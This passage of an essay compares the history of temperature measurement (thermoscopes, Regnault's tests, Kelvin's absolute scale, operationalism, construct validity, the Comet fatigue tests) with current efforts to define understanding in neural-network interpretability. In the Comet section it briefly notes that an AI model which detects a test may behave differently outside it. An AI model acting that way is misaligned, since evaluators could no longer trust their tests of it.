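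(L/δ)ᵈ × log p,

where L limits how steeply the function can change and p is the precision of the weights. With ten inputs, halving the error multiplies this term by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which makes accurate explanations look hopeless for anything with many inputs. But the formula is an upper bound. It shows that a network of that complexity is enough for any function of this kind, not that a particular function needs one. Some networks, such as the one that adds modulo 113, have much shorter descriptions, and the formula gives researchers no way to tell which.

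## Temperature, measured before it was defined

People put numbers on thermometers in the early 1600s, but the first definition of temperature that didn't depend on the substance inside the thermometer came in 1848. The current definition dates from 2019. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells much of this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reproduces many of the original measurements. The case is a good test of the critics' demand because physicists eventually got the kind of strict definition the critics want, and there is a detailed record of what physicists did before they had it.

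### Butter, cellars and boiling water

The first instruments, called thermoscopes, showed whether something was hotter or colder, but not by how much. *Evolution of temperature measurement* (Machin, 2024) describes the version Galileo made famous in the 1590s. A bulb of air sits on top of a glass tube whose lower end stands in water. When the air warms, it pushes the water down the tube.

People trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with the sense of touch, and then used thermoscopes to correct that sense. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope shows the same level throughout the lukewarm water, and most people will believe it over their hands. Chang holds that a new standard has to agree well enough with the old one, but may contradict it in particular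 cases.

To assign numbers to temperatures, instrument makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. They tried the hottest day in Florence, melting butter, a deep cellar under the Paris Observatory and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still. A thermometer from 1754 has eighteen scales so that its owner could convert between them.

When the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, according to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026). Differences in air pressure explained part of this. But after the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac later found that ordinary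 water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100.0°C in a metal one.

Henry Cavendish's remedy was to hold the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, and this worked well for a century. In about 1880, John Aitken found that steam can cool below its usual condensation temperature if it contains no dust. The steam point had seemed fixed because air on Earth is nearly always dusty and nobody had thought to filter it. Scientists had relied on a good standard without knowing that dust was one of the reasons it worked.

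### Checking a thermometer without knowing the temperature

Two fixed points settle only two readings. Suppose three thermometers, containing mercury, alcohol and water, all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam, and have evenly spaced marks in between. NYU's notes give their readings when someone puts them in the same place:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
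| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of the three liquids can expand evenly with temperature. To find out which, an experimenter would have to plot each liquid's volume against the true temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be right. In general, people who can observe only Y (a volume) need a law X = f(Y) to infer X (a temperature), but they can't test the law without measuring X in some other way.

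De Luc tried to find a trustworthy thermometer by mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points. He expected the mixture's temperature to be exactly halfway between the two, or 40 on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he judged mercury the best. However, the halfway rule holds only if warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and checking it would itself have required a trustworthy thermometer.

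In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. He reasoned that they must if that type gives the true temperature. Mercury thermometers disagreed. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 354.0°C and one made with another read 360.5°C. Air thermometers containing air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3°C over the range he tried.

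Regnault's test relies on almost no theory of heat, only the principle that an object has a single temperature at a given moment. But it can rule out one type of thermometer without proving that any other is correct. A thermometer filled with a different gas had drifted almost 3 degrees from the air thermometer by 320°C, and if the thermometers of each type had agreed perfectly with one another, the test could not have decided between the two types. Regnault also used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. He could do this because the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result.

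### Kelvin's scale and the shrinking error

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked with Regnault in Paris in 1845 and wanted a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. He found a basis for it in Sadi Carnot's 1824 analysis of an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat at a hot place, turns some of it into work and gives out the rest at a cold place. Carnot had shown that the efficiency of such an engine depends only on the two temperatures. After a first attempt in 1848, Thomson settled in 1854 on the rule

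T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂,

where Q₁ is the heat taken in at temperature T₁ and Q₂ is the heat given out at T₂. If an ideal engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, the hot place is at 4/3 of the absolute temperature of the cold one. So if the cold place is at 300 degrees above absolute zero, the hot one is at 400.

Nobody can use this strict definition directly, because it relies on an ideal engine, which has no friction and never lets heat flow between objects at different temperatures. Thomson and James Joule therefore turned to gases. A thermometer containing an ideal gas would follow Thomson's scale exactly. Real gases are not quite ideal, so they usually cool slightly when they flow through a narrow opening. Joule and Thomson measured this cooling and used it to calculate the air thermometer's error. Up to 300°C, the correction was less than half a degree.

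The calculation looks circular, since the corrections themselves depend on temperatures that somebody has to measure with an uncorrected thermometer. NYU's notes follow Chang in explaining why it works, using a formula from 1887 for the behaviour of a real gas:

pressure × volume = (1 − φ) × R × T, with φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³.

Here R is a constant, p₀ is standard pressure, T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice, and φ is the small amount by which the gas departs from the ideal. Calculating T requires φ, which itself depends on T. Suppose an experimenter measures melting ice at standard pressure and starts with a value for T that is 1 per cent too high, an error of about 2.7 degrees. This makes φ about 3 per cent too low, but φ is so small that the new value of T is wrong by only about 0.01 degrees. Recalculating φ from the new value reduces the error in T to about 0.00003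 degrees. The first thermometer therefore only had to be accurate enough for each correction to be smaller than the last.

Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". It could in principle settle on a wrong value, for instance if the formula for φ were mistaken, so it matters that methods with different weaknesses also agree. When Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury, an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and several alcohol thermometers all gave about −40°C. Chang also makes the stronger claim that an abstract quantity such as absolute temperature has no "real" values until someone successfully connects it to physical operations. One can doubt this and still accept his account of how the measurements improved.

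Since 2019 the definition has relied on the link between temperature and the motion of particles. In a gas of single atoms,

average energy of motion per atom = (3/2) × k × T,

where k is the Boltzmann constant. Physicists used to measure k. Now they have fixed it at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and the size of the kelvin follows from that number. At 300 kelvins, for example, the average energy is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. They could choose a value that left everyday temperatures unchanged only because they had already measured k very accurately with the older unit. The definition also prescribes no instrument. One that comes close to applying it directly calculates the temperature of argon from the speed of sound in the gas, and Machin says that a single measurement can take a week, so most laboratories use simpler thermometers and an agreed practical scale.

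Thomson's strict definition was useful because it let physicists see what the corrections were for and gave them a reason to prefer one consistent gas thermometer to another. But nobody could have used it without two centuries of thermometers built without such a definition. Physicists also measure things even though philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, still have little consensus on how to define "measurement".

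### One concept for each instrument

When different types of thermometer disagree, Percy Bridgman's operationalism leads to the view that each type measures its own quantity, so mercury temperature and alcohol temperature are two different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, at which every existing gauge broke down, and he became suspicious of words that people apply to new conditions without a way to measure what they mean. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Strictly, then, the length someone measures with a ruler and the distance an astronomer works out from light signals are two concepts, but Bridgman let them share a name as long as the results agreed wherever both methods worked.

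Carl Hempel objected that this would give science endless concepts of length and temperature, when it aims for a simple and unified account. Donald Gillies instead emphasised that if a method of measurement defines the concept, the method can't be wrong. On this view, each of Regnault's mercury thermometers would have correctly measured a slightly different quantity, so none would have been faulty and he would have had no reason to look for a better instrument.

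Mercury boils away at the temperatures in a kiln, so in the 18th century the potter Josiah Wedgwood built a scale based on how much pieces of clay shrink. The scale was all he needed for firing pots, but when he converted it to Fahrenheit, his furnace came out at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell replied that silver's melting point could not be as far above red heat as Wedgwood's figures implied, because anyone who works with silver crucibles knows how soon they melt after reaching a bright red heat. Daniell was relying on common knowledge about fires, fuel and hot metal, which is part of what "temperature" means even though none of it is a measuring procedure. The critics' own high-temperature scales were no better founded than Wedgwood's, and their main strength, as NYU's notes quote Chang, was "their agreement with each other".

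Bridgman later admitted that his 1927 statement, taken out of context, went too far. His caution about conditions not yet tested is still sensible, for example when researchers amplify a feature, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, far beyond its normal range.

### Construct validity

Psychologists had a similar problem, and fewer resources, when they tried to measure anxiety or intelligence, because no single behaviour defines either. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed treating such an attribute as a "construct", something researchers suppose people have and that shows up in several ways. A theory connects the construct to other things, some of them observable, and researchers check whether test scores behave as the theory predicts.

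An operation can test a concept without fully defining it. Scores on an anxiety questionnaire, for example, should rise before an examination, fall after successful treatment, and be higher among people whom clinicians independently judge to be anxious. They should not simply follow reading ability, which would suggest that some people had misunderstood the questions. A questionnaire that produces all these results is probably measuring something close to anxiety, even though none of them defines it.

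The weakness is that a failed prediction has several possible explanations. If scores don't rise before an examination, the questionnaire may be bad, the theory of anxiety may be wrong, or the students may not have cared about the examination. A researcher who is fond of the questionnaire can always blame one of the other two. Regnault's test used few assumptions, so he had fewer ways to explain away a failure. Psychologists still debate whether mental attributes are quantities. In *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, Sherry (2011) argues that temperature is a better model for that debate than formal theories of measurement.

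"Understanding a network" can be treated as a construct too. Current tests, from disabling a circuit to asking people to predict outputs, would be imperfect indicators of it. If an account did well on one test and badly on another, there would be reason to investigate, as there was when mercury and air thermometers disagreed. This approach is much less demanding than a strict definition, but researchers would still need to say in advance which results should agree.

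### Steam engines and the Comet

Engineers often have to work before the theory is ready. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and in the 1760s James Watt saved much fuel by condensing the steam in a separate chamber, which kept the main cylinder hot. Carnot's analysis came in 1824, and it wrongly assumed that an engine gives out as much heat as it takes in. Joule and Thomson corrected this error around 1850, when steam engines had been in use for well over a century. Engine builders could test what mattered to them, such as how much water an engine raised for each bushel of coal.

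The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in regular service, is a less reassuring precedent. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. De Havilland had tested for this danger by repeatedly pressurising and depressurising a section of fuselage to imitate flights. The section had lasted at least 16,000 cycles, more than twelve times as many as either aircraft.

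The company had previously used the same section for strength tests, at up to about twice the normal pressure. This overload permanently stretched the metal where the stress was greatest, such as at the corners of windows. When the pressure dropped, the surrounding metal squeezed the stretched parts, which slowed the growth of cracks in the later fatigue test. The aircraft in service had never been overloaded this way. When investigators at Farnborough put a complete Comet in a water tank and repeated the test, the cabin failed after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights.

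A strict definition of "airworthy" would not have helped, since nobody disputed that a cabin which bursts is unsafe. The test went wrong because the specimen differed from the aircraft in a way that the engineers didn't know was important. Tests of an AI model can go wrong similarly, since a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it. Someone who understood how an overload affects fatigue would have insisted on testing a fresh section. Working tests are therefore safest where people understand the mechanism well enough to know which differences matter, or where failures show up quickly and do little harm, as with a steam pump that burned too much coal and mostly just cost more to run.

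### Is research on networks at the thermoscope stage?

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on networks is at a similar early stage. It calls present understanding "primitive" and says that engineers still find most training methods by trial and error, but it notes that steam engines also came before thermodynamics. As evidence that a theory is coming, it cites simplified networks that can be solved exactly and simple empirical laws, such as those for how performance improves as networks grow, which it compares to the laws of Kepler and Boyle. It also argues that the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information, since researchers can record every weight and activation and repeat any experiment.

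That is an advantage over De Luc, who needed four weeks to prepare one flask of water. Copies of a trained network are also identical, unlike any two thermometers. Regnault, however, could build on older results because water boiled in 1847 as it had in 1776. Within months, companies replace the language models that researchers most want to explain, and a feature found in one model may have no counterpart in the next.

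Research on the insides of networks also lacks instruments that agree with one another. Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds agree much less closely than Regnault's mercury thermometers did. Researchers also have no common unit for how well they understand a network. They use percentages of variance, bits of surprise or percentage points of accuracy, and nobody can convert between these the way the owner of the eighteen-scale thermometer could convert between its scales.

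The instruments might never converge in this way. Williams and colleagues note that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers don't yet share basic concepts and methods. But if Williams and colleagues are right that a network may have no single correct division into parts, not every disagreement shows that the field is immature. Regnault could assume that an object has one temperature, but different autoencoders could find different features in the same network without any of them being faulty. Their predictions about what happens when someone intervenes on the network should still match, so Regnault's test would be fairer if researchers compared those predictions instead of the lists of features.

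Others doubt that more precise work of the same kind will help. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist, meaning that it tries to explain a complex system from its smallest parts. Williams and colleagues reject this charge, arguing that mechanisms exist at many levels. But the history of temperature gives the critics some support. Temperature is an average over a huge number of particles, and physicists learned to measure it without knowing what any single particle was doing. Simon and colleagues are looking for quantities of this type, and expect their theory to relate to mechanistic interpretability roughly as physics relates to biology. Thermometry is therefore a better precedent for their project than for the search for circuits, which aims to find out what particular parts do.

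Physicists did once make progress by sorting out their words. Until about 1760, people commonly used "heat" both for how hot something is and for how much heat it contains. Joseph Black separated the two, partly by observing that melting ice absorbs a lot of heat without getting warmer. Sherry credits his work with making it possible to tell a true thermometer from a thermoscope. Black's distinction let experimenters know which of the two things they were measuring, almost a century before temperature had a strict definition. Williams and colleagues see a similar confusion in the word "feature", which can mean either a pattern inside the network or the property of the input that the pattern stands for, and they want researchers to keep these meanings apart.
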